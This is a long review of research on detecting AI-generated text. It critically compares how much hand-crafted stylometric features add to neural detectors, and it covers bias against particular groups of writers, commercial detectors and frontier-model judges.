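In 2025, Zhang and Xie tested whether combining several kinds of features is worth the extra computing time, and concluded that it is not. Their system combines DeBERTa-v3-large with grammatical features and GPT-2 statistics. On two small datasets of questions and answers, it was 0.4 and 0.5 points more accurate than a BERT detector, but it took 485 milliseconds per text instead of 115. They argue that modern networks already capture most of the useful signals, and that researchers would do better to use computing power for larger models.

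The table shows the researchers' main accuracy figures. Wiki-HC covers geography, biology, physics and chess, and HC3-ALL is a sample of ChatGPT and human answers in four other fields. The log-probability detector uses only the probability a language model assigns to the text. The last column is the average accuracy from training on each dataset and testing on the other.

| Detector | Wiki-HC | HC3-ALL | Across datasets |
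|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 88.31% | 87.64% | 84.40% |
| BERT | 89.27% | 89.84% | 81.55% |
| Full system | 89.7% ± 1.2 | 90.3% ± 0.9 | 84.2% ± 1.7 |

The in-domain gains are smaller than the margins reported for the full system, so the experiment cannot distinguish them from zero. The paper does not define these margins and reports none for BERT. The datasets are also very small. Wiki-HC has 1,566 question-and-answer pairs, or about 3,100 texts if each has one human and one machine answer. If a fifth of those texts formed the test set, a 0.4-point difference would amount to fewer than three texts.

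More fundamentally, Zhang and Xie's system differs from BERT in its encoder as well as in the added features, so the difference of 0.4 points measures the combined effect of both changes. Their separate test of the components includes a closer baseline.

| Components | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| DeBERTa part alone | 84.8% ± 1.6 |
| DeBERTa and GPT-2 statistics | 86.4% ± 1.4 |
| DeBERTa and grammatical features | 87.2% ± 1.3 |
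| All three, without adaptive weighting | 88.9% ± 1.1 |
| Full system | 89.7% ± 1.2 |

The full system scores 4.9 points higher than its encoder alone. The grammatical features alone add 2.4 points, which contradicts the claim that DeBERTa already captures what they measure. Taken at face value, these results favor the features, although the paper reports a negative result.

But the DeBERTa baseline scores 4.5 points below the BERT detector, and even below the log-probability score, although DeBERTa-v3-large is generally a stronger encoder than BERT. Training such a large network on so few texts may have gone badly, and the features may then have made up for a poorly trained encoder, as the correction networks did at SemEval. The DeBERTa part also includes an adapter and extra training objectives, so it is not a plain detector.

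The results across datasets are more favourable to the system, but not clearly to its style features. The system averaged 2.6 points more than BERT, but the log-probability score, which needs neither a fine-tuned encoder nor a parser, did slightly better than both. The system's inputs include GPT-2's word probabilities, which could account for its entire advantage over BERT. Zhang and Xie did not test the grammatical features and the GPT-2 statistics separately across datasets.

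On these two datasets, the system had no clear in-domain advantage over BERT and took about four times as long to run. The experiment does not show that hand-crafted features are redundant with a well-trained encoder, because it did not include a well-trained DeBERTa. It also does not support the paper's suggestion that simple BERT detectors are a "practical performance ceiling" for most uses.

### The gains side by side

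The most informative comparisons keep the encoder fixed and start from a plain detector that works reasonably well. Apart from PetKaz's results, which depended on the training data, the gains in these comparisons were about one to seven points, mostly near two. In Kumarage and colleagues' data, the gain was largest where plain RoBERTa was weakest and smallest where it was already 98% accurate. Mady and colleagues found almost no in-domain gain in a much larger experiment, so a small benefit with little training data may disappear with more.

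The table gives differences in percentage points of accuracy or F1, as each paper reports them. None of these comparisons includes a control that replaces the features with shuffled values, word count or a second encoder.

| Study | Encoder | Gain over plain detector | Was the comparison clean? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumarage and colleagues, own tweets | RoBERTa | 1.1 to 6.8 | Partly: same encoder, but no spread between runs |
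| Kumarage and colleagues, TweepFake | RoBERTa | 1.5 | Partly: same limits |
| Petukhova and colleagues, full data | RoBERTa | −1 | Partly: development set only, new generator |
| Petukhova and colleagues, resampled data | RoBERTa | 12 | Partly: best of several feature sets on the development set |
| Ciccarelli and colleagues | RoBERTa | 10.6 | No: skewed baseline, and more training data for the features |
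| AL-Smadi, English essays | ELECTRA-small | 2.4 | Partly: same encoder, but one run and no length control |
| AL-Smadi, Arabic essays | AraELECTRA | 1.5 | Partly: same limits, and possibly a very small test set |
| Agrahari and colleagues, English essays | BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa | 25.1 to 36.1 | No: plain detectors failed |
| Agrahari and colleagues, Arabic essays | AraBERT, XLM-RoBERTa | 2.2 to 2.3 | Partly: sensible baselines, but training may have differed |
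| Abburi and colleagues | RoBERTa and E5 | Perhaps 4.5 | No: no figure for the encoders alone |
| Zhang and Xie, against BERT | DeBERTa | 0.4 to 0.5 | No: different encoder |
| Zhang and Xie, against their DeBERTa part | DeBERTa | 4.9 | No: weak baseline, and GPT-2 statistics among the features |

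## Gains on unfamiliar domains, generators and rewritten text

Neural detectors make few errors on familiar text, so stylometric features have little to correct there. The more important claim is that features help on unfamiliar text, where detectors without them do worse because they overfit their training data. If the claim is right, adding features to an otherwise unchanged detector should help little on familiar text and much more on unfamiliar text. Few researchers have run that comparison. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (May 2026) makes the fullest attempt, but it includes a version without features for only one of its two combined detectors.

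### From ChatGPT answers to other kinds of text

The researchers trained their detectors on HC3 PLUS, a collection of human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions that also includes translated, summarised and paraphrased texts. The training set has 74,020 texts of each class. For each detector, they tried thresholds from 0.10 to 0.90 in steps of 0.01 and kept the one with the highest balanced accuracy on HC3 PLUS validation texts. They then tested each detector at that threshold on the 78,766 English texts of M4, which cover five domains and eight generators. Keeping the threshold fixed resembles real use, because the operator rarely has labelled texts from each new domain.

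The table shows balanced accuracy. The M4 average gives each domain equal weight.

| Test texts | Plain BERT | BERT and features | Gain (points) | Plain RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC3 PLUS, questions and answers | 98.26% | 98.83% | 0.57 | 99.54% |
| HC3 PLUS, rewritten texts | 85.97% | 86.16% | 0.19 | 86.58% |
| M4, Wikipedia | 87.4% | 90.0% | 2.6 | 68.9% |
| M4, WikiHow | 80.7% | 81.3% | 0.6 | 65.0% |
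| M4, Reddit | 85.8% | 86.4% | 0.6 | 73.8% |
| M4, arXiv abstracts | 69.4% | 75.55% | 6.15 | 92.3% |
| M4, peer reviews | 74.9% | 76.3% | 1.4 | 89.3% |
| M4 average | 79.6% | 81.9% | 2.3 | 77.9% |

The BERT results fit the claim when gains are measured in percentage points, because the gain on M4 is four times the gain on familiar questions. They fit less well when gains are measured as a share of plain BERT's errors, because the features removed about a third of those errors on familiar questions, 11% on M4 and 1% on rewritten texts. The features barely helped on rewritten texts even though rewriting is supposed to expose overfitting. According to the paper, refitting a detector's threshold to the rewritten texts gains 0.48 points, more than the features added to BERT.

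More than half of the total gain on M4 comes from arXiv abstracts. The average gain over the other four domains is 1.3 points.

### What the features changed in BERT

The gain on M4 came entirely from fewer false positives. In the published detection rates, weighted by the number of texts in each domain, plain BERT flagged 14.0% of human texts and caught 75.2% of machine texts. With the features, it flagged 7.0% of human texts and caught 72.8% of machine texts.

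Most of those false positives were scientific abstracts. Plain BERT flagged 41.5% of the human abstracts from arXiv, about 1,240 texts, while the detector with features flagged about 890 human texts across all five domains. The features must therefore have cut the false-positive rate on abstracts by at least 12 points, which accounts for nearly all of the improvement on arXiv. Halving false positives would be valuable, but it is a much narrower benefit than general robustness to new domains and generators.

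The earlier bell-curve model suggests that the features improved BERT's ranking of texts, and that a different threshold alone would not have produced the same change. Plain BERT's two pooled rates correspond to a separation of 1.76 standard deviations between human and machine scores. With the best possible threshold, that separation would allow a balanced accuracy of about 81.0%, only half a point above what plain BERT achieved. The rates with features correspond to a separation of 2.08. This estimate assumes that human and machine scores have equal spread. AUROC would show directly whether the ranking improved, but the paper doesn't report it for either version of BERT on M4.

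Chance is harder to rule out as an explanation for the 2.3-point gain. The paper reports one result for each version of BERT, apparently from a single training run. The combined DeBERTa detector varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.04 points. If both versions of BERT varied as much, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of 1.47 points, and two equally good detectors would differ by 2.3 points or more roughly one time in eight. DeBERTa's share of human texts classified correctly varied even more, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points.

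Whatever its true size, the gain also cannot be attributed to the style measures alone. The ablation described below shows that the detector's 30 features include some of the GPT-2 perplexity statistics, and the researchers did not train a version of BERT with only the style measures.

The last column of the table shows how much the choice of encoder matters. Plain RoBERTa scored 17 points higher than BERT with features on arXiv abstracts, where the features helped BERT most, but 21 points lower on Wikipedia. The two plain encoders fail on different domains, so averaging their scores might have gained more than the features did. The researchers did not run this second-transformer control.

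### The result for DeBERTa

The paper's abstract highlights a stronger detector, DeBERTa with 30 features, which reached a balanced accuracy of 85.97% on M4. That is 6.4 points above plain BERT's average, but the two detectors also differ in encoder and loss weighting, and the paper reports no result for plain DeBERTa.

The two percentages are also calculated differently. The 85.97% comes from pooling all of M4's texts before computing the two detection rates, while plain BERT's 79.6% is an average over domains. Averaged over domains, DeBERTa with features scored a mean of 83.15% across five runs. That is 3.5 points above plain BERT, and the difference still reflects all three changes combined.

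Changing the loss weights and refitting the threshold may have mattered more than the features. The researchers' first DeBERTa detector used 30 features and ordinary cross-entropy, and its published detection rates imply a pooled balanced accuracy of 80.4%. After they made those two changes, it rose 5.6 points to 85.97%, with the same encoder and number of features. Some of that rise may be luck. The researchers also do not say which data they used to judge this configuration the best, and if they used M4, it was no longer an unfamiliar test.

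The paper also compares DeBERTa with Fast-DetectGPT, which uses a language model's word probabilities and needs no training on labelled texts. Fast-DetectGPT scored 77.28% on M4. DeBERTa beat it, but plain BERT and plain RoBERTa did too, so this comparison is not evidence that the features help.

Results are much worse on AI-Text-Detection-Pile, a collection of about 1.03 million human texts and 364,000 machine texts. DeBERTa with features caught 88.2% of the machine texts but recognised only 55.5% of the human ones, so it wrongly flagged about 457,000 texts. Its AUROC was 0.815, compared with 0.876 for plain BERT. Its balanced accuracy was 71.9%, compared with 75.7% for plain BERT, as calculated from plain BERT's published accuracy and F1. The two detectors use different encoders, so the features may not have caused the gap, but a user who chose between them based on the M4 result would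 have chosen the worse one for this collection.

The researchers also tested newer generators, and DeBERTa with features caught 99.6% of answers by Gemini 2.0 Flash to HC3 PLUS questions and 82.7% of answers by the later Gemini 3.0 Pro. This test included no detector without features, so the figures show how hard the texts were to detect, not how much the features helped. The paper's breakdown by generator on M4 also covers only detectors with features. There, BERT with features caught 98.2% of ChatGPT's texts but 29.8% of BLOOMZ's and 12.8% of LLaMA's, so the features did not make BERT robust to new generators.

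Mady and colleagues later obtained mostly negative results with a larger DeBERTa, but these do not directly contradict the BERT result. A small encoder trained on the output of a single generator has more to gain from stylometric features than a large one trained on the output of many.

### Rewritten text from an unfamiliar generator

In *Hybrid Feature-Embedding Models for Robust AI Text Detection*, Knudsen and Hardmeier (2025) trained detectors on about 680,000 texts from AI-Text-Detection-Pile, whose machine texts come from GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-J and ChatGPT. To test the detectors on unfamiliar text, they had Llama-3-8B rewrite 5,000 of the machine texts in three ways. One was an ordinary rewrite, and the other two aimed to make the text harder to detect.

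Their hybrid detector joins 925 features to a representation from DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and passes both through a small network. Few of the features are stylometric. Of the 925, 500 are word frequencies and 385 come from Sentence-BERT, a neural network that represents the meaning of sentences. The remaining 40 include readability, passive verbs, the depth of syntax trees and perplexity.

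The plain detector and the hybrid both use DistilBERT, but Knudsen and Hardmeier fine-tuned it only for the plain detector. Their experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the features from the effect of not fine-tuning the encoder, and Dugan and colleagues' results with Gemma suggest that an encoder can transfer better without fine-tuning. A matched baseline would use the unchanged encoder with the same small network and no features.

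On the original test texts, plain DistilBERT was more accurate than the hybrid (98.3% against 94.1%). According to the paper, the hybrid was more stable on the altered texts and had higher precision, between 96.9% and 97.2% compared with about 96% for DistilBERT.

The precision figures are inconsistent with the paper's reported accuracy and class balance. The paper states that each altered test set has 5,000 human and 5,000 machine texts. With equal classes, the hybrid's published precision and recall on ordinary rewrites would give an accuracy of 94.7%, but the paper reports 92.1%. The figures for the other two sets disagree in the same way. All three sets of figures would be almost exactly consistent if the hybrid had been tested on about three machine texts for each human one. A larger share of machine texts raises precision automatically, because there are more correct flags for every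 false one.

Under that assumption, the hybrid flagged about 8% of human texts as machine-written, close to the 7.4% implied by its results on the original test. DistilBERT's figures do fit a test with equal numbers of human and machine texts, and they imply a false-positive rate of 3.4%. The hybrid would then have lower precision than DistilBERT on a balanced test. The following table uses these reconstructed rates to calculate the hybrid's balanced accuracy on altered texts.

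| Machine texts in the test | Caught by DistilBERT | Caught by hybrid | Balanced accuracy, DistilBERT | Balanced accuracy, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.7% | 95.4% | 98.3% | 94.1% |
| Ordinary rewrites | 79.1% | 92.1% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| Altered to avoid detection, first set | 86.4% | 84.5% | 91.5% | 88.3% |
| Altered to avoid detection, second set | 84.2% | 82.6% | 90.4% | 87.3% |

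On ordinary rewrites, the hybrid caught 13 points more of the machine texts. On the two sets meant to avoid detection, it was about three points worse. The paper emphasises that the hybrid's F1 fell less between the original texts and the second of these sets, by 4.9 points compared with 8.5. But the hybrid scored lower on both, so the smaller fall doesn't help anyone using the detector.

Without DistilBERT, boosted trees on the same 925 features flagged 4% of human texts in the original test, but the published figures imply that they flagged 52%, 58% and 78% in the three altered sets. All the human texts come from the original test set, and a detector's score for a human text should not depend on which machine texts accompany it. These figures are therefore poor evidence that rewriting defeats the features. Someone may have recomputed the word weights or the scaling separately for each test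 set.

### New generators in Chinese

In *Research on AI-generated Chinese text detection method based on deep learning*, Su, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested the same encoder with and without features, but only in-domain. They combined a large Chinese version of RoBERTa with six features: the counts of four punctuation marks, the number of sentences and the standard deviation of sentence length. Their data covered news, social media, shopping reviews, answers to questions, academic abstracts and literature. They trained on 80% of the texts and tested on the rest.

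Plain RoBERTa was 93.1% accurate and the combined detector 96.9%. Part of that difference comes from the combined detector's larger final classifier. RoBERTa with the same classifier and no features reached 94.3%, so the features added 2.6 points. All of that gain seems to come from one feature, the standard deviation of sentence length. Without it, accuracy fell to 94.1%, slightly below the version with no features. The researchers report no repeated runs.

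The test on new generators used 4,000 human abstracts from a Chinese database of academic papers and 4,000 written by each of DeepSeek R1, Phi-4 and Qwen 2.5. The combined detector's accuracy was 91.2% on DeepSeek, 92.5% on Phi-4 and 88.9% on Qwen. No other detector was tested, so these results don't show whether RoBERTa alone would have done better or worse. The domain was not new, since the training data included abstracts from the same database.

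The detector flagged 15% of the human abstracts, based on the published precision and recall, compared with about 3% of human texts in the main test. The standard deviation of sentence length, the feature that mattered most in-domain, may have contributed to these errors. It averaged 33 among human abstracts that the detector classified correctly, 26 among those it wrongly flagged, and 18 among machine abstracts that it caught. Researchers who write sentences of even length therefore look more like machines on this measure. The averages do not prove that this feature caused the errors, because the groups also differ in punctuation and length.

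Su and colleagues call their punctuation features densities, but their formulas count the marks without dividing by length, so the features partly measure how long a text is. The machine abstracts that the detector identified correctly averaged 10.9 sentences, while the human abstracts that it classified correctly averaged 4.6. Because the prompt asked for 300 to 400 words, the features partly reflect that instruction. Text from a new generator given the same instruction would resemble these machine abstracts for reasons unrelated to the generator's style.

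### Which features transfer

The studies also differ on which features remain useful on new text. In *Feature-Augmented Transformers*, removing the readability features lowered DeBERTa's balanced accuracy on M4 by 1.65 points, the largest drop for any group in the published results. Removing the vocabulary features lowered it by 1.52 points, the group labelled "stylometric" by 1.04 and perplexity by 0.79. With readability as the only group, the detector scored 83.15%, the same as the five-run average of the detector with all 30 features.

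By contrast, El Attar and colleagues found that removing readability features from their feature-based classifier barely changed its macro F1 on unfamiliar text, from 0.811 to 0.810. Removing lexical richness had by far the largest effect of any feature group.

Random variation could explain much of the disagreement. The drop of 1.65 points is only about 1.1 times the standard deviation of a difference between two DeBERTa runs, and the gap of 0.13 points between readability and vocabulary is too small to be meaningful. The paper does not say whether the researchers retrained the detector after removing each group or only blanked out its values. They also kept the threshold fixed, so removing a group could lower balanced accuracy by shifting the scores, even if the detector ranked texts just as well. Readability and vocabulary may both help, but this ablation does not show which helps more.

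The two experiments also measure different things, because an ablation measures what a feature group adds to everything that remains. Removing El Attar and colleagues' two readability features left 282 others, including the numbers of characters, sentences and long words and ratings of how early people learn each word, so much of the information about difficulty remained. The DeBERTa detector had only 30 features, drawn from a pool with six readability formulas, so removing the group may have left fewer substitutes. But it also had an encoder, which El Attar and colleagues' classifier lacked, and the encoder may already represent vocabulary well enough to make those features less necessary.

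Prompts probably matter too. El Attar and colleagues' generators continued the first 30 words of a human text, and continuations tend to be about as hard to read as their openings. ChatGPT's answers in HC3 PLUS start from a question, so their level of formality came from the model, while that of the human answers came from forums and other sources. Readability should therefore separate the classes better in HC3 PLUS. It may not do so elsewhere, since human scientific abstracts are also hard to read.

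Knudsen and Hardmeier's published averages show how differently features can behave when a new model rewrites a text. Flesch Reading Ease averaged 73.6 for human texts and 62.8 for the original machine texts. After Llama-3 rewrote the machine texts, the average was 61.2 for ordinary rewrites and about 50 for the other two sets, so the difference kept its direction and grew. Passive verbs behaved otherwise. Human texts averaged 1.5 of them and machine texts 2.4, but ordinary rewrites averaged 1.4. Burstiness, which in this paper measures how unevenly a text repeats its words, was higher in machine texts than in human ones before rewriting and lower afterwards. A detector that had learned to treat frequent passives or high burstiness as signs of a machine would have looked for the wrong thing. (Both measures also depend on length, and the rewrites may have been shorter.)

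This supports readability over some other features, though only for one human collection and one new generator. Baidya and colleagues instead found that the most useful features in their larger set were the variation in perplexity between sentences, the density of connecting words and the density of phrases typical of chatbots. The first is a language-model score, and the last depends on lists of phrases that become outdated as models change. Xia and colleagues included readability and vocabulary among their 80 features, but found no significant correlation between shifts in any of them and the accuracy of neural detectors across datasets. In a survey cited by Pudasaini and colleagues, Terčon and Dobrovoljc concluded that no single feature is reliable and that the importance of each varies with the generator and the dataset.

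*Beyond Surface Cues* (2026), a study of Korean text, measures each feature's effect size in three domains. The effect size is the difference between the feature's human and machine averages, divided by its standard deviation. Essays and editorials shared several of the strongest features, such as the proportion of formal discourse markers, and the paper concludes that features with larger effect sizes generalise better. Before building a detector, a researcher can compute effect sizes in several training domains and discard features whose difference changes direction. The direction may still reverse in a new domain, as it did for type-token ratio between PAN and COLING.

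### When the source gives the answer away

A feature can also transfer between test sets only because the same accident of data collection separates human from machine text in both. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, the study of detection in Russian, shows how strong such accidents can be. Its corpus has 803 human documents from before 2022 and 1,079 documents by four recent language models. Its main trained detector is logistic regression on 22 style features. The study did not fine-tune an encoder, with or without style features, so it cannot show whether they improve one.

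The study tested this classifier on 18 splits that held out whole sources, genres, topics or models. Its median AUROC was 0.9973 across the 13 splits where AUROC was defined, but a classifier given only the name of each document's source had a median AUROC of 1.0000. No source in the corpus supplied both human and machine texts, so holding out a source does not remove the link between a text's source and whether a human or a machine wrote it.

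At a threshold of 0.5, the source-only classifier's median false-positive rate was 100%. In the typical split, it ranked every machine text above every human one but still labelled all the human texts machine-written.

The style features also picked up some traces of how the documents were collected. Faulty extraction from web pages had left repeated sentences in some human documents but in none of the machine ones. Before most of these faults were corrected, the classifier wrongly flagged 49.5% of the human documents in which more than a tenth of sentences were repeats, compared with 11.6% of the other human documents. In one document, a change to the markup for bold type changed which lines the program counted as headings, although the processed text stayed the same. The document's estimated probability of being machine-written fell from at least 0.97 to at most 0.23 in all six versions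 of the classifier that could score it.

Instructions to the writer had a smaller effect. The study gave the same models the same tasks with either a neutral brief or a strict editorial one, so the differences within each pair come from the brief. The strict brief raised a hand-weighted style index by 3.3 points on a scale of 100. It also raised the trained classifier's machine probability by 5.2 percentage points, measured only on texts written for search engines. The average log-probability under a Russian language model did not change detectably. A person following a rigid template might also receive a higher score, although the study did not run this experiment with human writers.

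The error rates for human texts fit that concern. The median false-positive rate was 3.8% for all human documents and 6.6% for scientific ones. When the study held out texts written for search engines, the classifier flagged 31% of all human documents in the test and 52% of the scientific ones. Plain BERT also did worst on scientific writing in M4, and there the added features did reduce false positives. In the Russian corpus, a detector that used only such features had the same weakness. Every formal text in that corpus was scientific, so the study could not tell whether formal style or the sources of the scientific texts caused it.

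## Costs, side benefits and stronger alternatives

Stylometric features add running time and maintenance, and they can increase false accusations against some groups of writers. A small gain in accuracy may not justify them if the same effort on training data or a newer encoder would help more.

### Computing and upkeep

Counting words and punctuation takes almost no time. Grammatical features need a parser, and if that parser is a transformer, as in StyloMetrix, the detector has to run a second transformer on every text. Maurer's timing of elfen implies about 75 milliseconds per exam question, or about 21 hours on a laptop for a million such texts. Zhang and Xie's system, which also ran GPT-2, took 4.2 times as long per text as BERT. A company filtering millions of web pages would notice the extra time, unlike a teacher checking 30 essays.

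Maintaining hand-crafted features can take more work than computing them. A parser update can change a text's feature values, so the operator has to keep the old version or retrain the detector. Each additional language needs its own parser and word lists. Readability formulas also need new constants, since those in the Flesch formula, for example, reflect English sentence and word lengths.

A plain detector avoids this work, but it still needs training texts in each language. Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026) report in *GPTZero* that nearly 15% of the texts submitted to GPTZero, a commercial detector, are not in English. The company's non-English training data are almost as large as its English data.

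### False positives by group of writers

People writing in a second language often use a narrower vocabulary, so a detector that treats low lexical richness as a sign of machine writing will tend to flag their work. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing and Information* (2025), a thesis, describes the best-known evidence, which Liang and colleagues published in 2023. Detectors of that time flagged more than half of a set of essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, but almost no essays by US eighth-graders. The detectors were evidently responding to vocabulary. They flagged fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT made the word choice more like a native speaker's, even though a language model had now edited them, and they flagged more of the eighth-graders' essays after ChatGPT simplified the word choice.

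Companies that sell detectors say they have largely solved this problem. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) gives a false-positive rate of 0% on the 91 TOEFL essays and 0.09%, or about five essays, on 5,600 essays by Asian university students learning English. It gives a rate of 7.7% on the TOEFL essays for a version of GPTZero from late 2023. Zero errors in 91 essays is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so the larger set is better evidence. Pangram ran both tests itself, and it attributes the TOEFL result to the composition of its training set. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) notes that Pangram's May 2026 version has a lower false-positive rate on non-native English, so the versions before it still had room to improve.

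Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 open detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native speakers, before and after professional editors corrected the English. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Editing lowered the rate for the MAGE detector from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised it for Fast-DetectGPT from 25.2% to 31.6%.

The editors barely changed the usual stylometric measures. In a sample of 6,000 manuscripts, the average type-token ratio (TTR) rose from 0.407 to 0.412, and the estimated school grade needed to read the text fell from 14.51 to 14.42. The MAGE detector, a plain neural network, must therefore have responded mainly to other changes in the wording, so adding TTR or readability would probably not have made its classifications more stable. The study shows that detectors respond to polished English, but without a comparison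 group of native speakers it cannot show how much more often they flag non-native writers.

The training data determine which writers a feature puts at risk of being wrongly flagged. In Shan and colleagues' data, machine texts had a more varied vocabulary than human ones, so a detector trained on them would be more likely to flag writers with a wide vocabulary. In the COLING averages, human texts had the more varied vocabulary. A detector trained on human essays by language learners, as in the Academic Essay Authenticity Challenge, could learn to treat fluent English as a sign of machine writing.

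Detectors without hand-crafted features can also treat groups differently. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran OpenAI's 2019 detector of GPT-2 text, a fine-tuned RoBERTa, on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. Posts from the autism forums were shorter on average, and the detector flagged short posts more often, but the difference remained when the researchers cut every post to 300 words (1.7% against 1.2%). The detector is old, and not everyone who posts in those forums is autistic.

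Hand-crafted features have the advantage that a researcher can compute each one's average for different groups of human writers before training, and drop the features whose averages differ sharply. The researcher still needs to measure the finished detector's false-positive rate separately for each group, with and without the features. This takes many texts, because even with 1,000 human texts in a group and a true rate of 1%, the margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points either way.

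### Explanations

Many researchers value hand-crafted features because they make a detector's verdict easier to explain. A student can understand and dispute the claim that their sentences are unusually even in length, but not a list of 768 numbers from an encoder.

If a classifier has a single linear layer and uses only features, each feature's weight multiplied by its value is its exact contribution to the score. In a combined detector, the encoder also contributes. Suppose the encoder adds 3.0 to a text's score and the features add 0.4, of which 0.3 comes from TTR. The machine probability is σ(3.4), or 0.968. Without TTR's contribution, it would still be 0.957. An explanation that named varied vocabulary as the most important feature would be correct, but it would leave out the encoder's 3.0, which is the main reason for the verdict.

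The weight itself can also mislead. If the encoder's representation already contains the TTR, the detector's total includes

a · TTR + v · TTR = (a + v) · TTR

where *a* is the weight on the encoder's copy and *v* the weight on the hand-written feature. Only the sum affects the verdict. Weights of 0 and 1 produce the same detector as weights of 1.5 and −0.5, but in the second case the feature's negative weight makes a high TTR look like a sign of human writing. Two training runs could therefore give the same verdicts and opposite explanations. Encoders contain only approximate copies of most features, but even an approximate copy makes the weights unreliable.

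A better test is to change the text in the way the explanation mentions and see whether the score moves, as Dugan and colleagues did with peer reviews. GPTZero's Deep Scan uses a related method that estimates how much each sentence affects the detector's score. On 100 documents, removing the highest-ranked sentences lowered the estimated probability that the text was machine-written, as it should if the ranking is correct. This method works on a plain detector, but it identifies only which sentences mattered, not what was wrong with them.

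### More varied training data and newer encoders

Changing the training texts can affect detection far more than adding features has in published studies. In *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection*, a University of Waterloo thesis, David (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa on text from one OpenAI model at a time and tested it on text from the others. The table gives the share of machine texts caught at a 1% false-positive rate, averaged over ten seeds.

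| Training generator | Tested on GPT-3.5 | Tested on GPT-4o | Tested on GPT-4.1 | Tested on o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 97% | 92% | 57% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 98% | 81% | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 80% | 96% | 75% |
| o4-mini | 56% | 76% | 96% | 98% |

Training on GPT-4.1 texts instead of GPT-3.5 texts raised the detection of o4-mini texts by 53 points, even though the GPT-4.1 dataset had 667 examples for each kind of writing and the GPT-3.5 dataset had about 4,000. But newer training texts do not always transfer better. A detector trained on Claude 3 Opus caught 58% of texts by the newer Claude 4 Sonnet, while one trained on Claude 4 Sonnet caught 48% of texts by Claude 3 Opus.

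Training on many generators at once may not solve this problem. David tried it with a larger encoder, DeBERTa-v3-large, and a much stricter false-positive rate of 0.1%. A detector trained on four OpenAI models caught an average of 72.9% of GPT-4o texts, but one trained on OpenAI and Anthropic models together caught only 38.0%. David suggests that the more varied data contained conflicting signals.

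The evidence for this is weak, because the 38.0% averages results from three random seeds: 7.7%, 16.4% and 90.0%. David also measured the false-positive rate needed to catch 90% of machine texts. Averaged over the four OpenAI models, it was 0.57% for the detector trained on both families and 0.64% for the one trained on OpenAI models alone. For the Anthropic models, the detector trained on both families was slightly worse than the specialised one, at 0.56% against 0.43%.

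The thesis also reports results for Binoculars, a detector that compares how predictable a text is to two language models. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 62% of academic texts by GPT-3.5 but 0% of those by GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. RoBERTa detectors trained on each of these models caught all of them. A combined detector whose gain comes from GPT-2 perplexity could similarly lose that gain on text from newer generators.

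*IdeaLens* introduces ProseLens, a detector built on a newer encoder that takes only the raw text as input. It is an open language model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion active per token, fine-tuned on roughly 842,000 web documents that Pangram had labelled. Across 19 evaluations, it caught 98.9% of fully machine-written documents at a false-positive rate of 0.7%. EditLens-3B, the strongest earlier open detector in the comparison, caught 81.8% at 0.2%. Some of this gap comes from the different false-positive rates, but ProseLens roughly matched the commercial Pangram 4, which caught 97.3% at 0.3%. The developers have released the model, so a researcher can start from it instead of BERT.

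### Commercial detectors

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors, Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero, with an open RoBERTa detector on 1,992 passages, including news, reviews and résumés. On medium-length and long passages, Pangram had almost no false positives and missed almost no machine texts. It was the only detector that could keep false positives at or below 0.5% and still detect machine text accurately. Jabarian and Imas judged the RoBERTa detector unsuitable for high-stakes use. Pangram cost about half as much as OriginalityAI and about a third as much as GPTZero for each machine text correctly flagged.

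Companies' own tests can rank detectors differently. In Adam and colleagues' tests, GPTZero caught more than 97% of machine texts in all five domains with false-positive rates below 1%, while Pangram caught fewer than 90% in some of them. Independent checks are therefore more useful. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from a control period, when machine text should have been very rare. Pangram flagged two pages, while an open detector flagged 1,593. On a benchmark of non-English texts, Pangram caught 70.8% of machine texts and the open detector caught 36.3%.

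Neither company presents hand-crafted features as the basis of its current detector. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) describes a deep-learning classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.0041%, a false-negative rate of 0.3396% and an AUROC of 0.9916. These figures cannot all come from one score on one test set, because the two error rates would imply an AUROC of at least 0.9965. Adam and colleagues describe a deep-learning model that classifies whole documents and single sentences and was trained on labelled texts, including paraphrased and disguised ones. They keep its architecture secret, so outsiders cannot rule out additional inputs.

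GPTZero's first detector used perplexity and burstiness, but Tian writes in *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection* that the company dropped both in autumn 2023, when it moved to deep learning. The date is uncertain because the September 2025 version of GPTZero's *How do I interpret burstiness or perplexity?* still listed both as inputs, although the July 2026 version gives the autumn 2023 date too. None of these pages reports a test of the new detector with and without the two measures, so the change doesn't show that they were useless.

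*SnapJudge* (2026), which presents a detector for mathematical writing, found that the commercial detector Pangram 4 caught only 32.4% of machine-written proofs in text extracted from PDF files. Extraction damages formulas, which would also make a generic set of style features less reliable.

### Frontier models

The newest general-purpose language models can detect machine text without training for the task. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one document at a time and a fixed prompt, with no examples or web access. The prompt asked who had written the prose and who had come up with the ideas. The table shows how often each detector correctly identified the source of the prose in a sample of 860 documents.

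| Detector | Human prose, human ideas | Human prose, AI ideas | AI prose, AI ideas | AI prose, human ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 96.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.6% | 96.0% | 98.6% | 79.6% |
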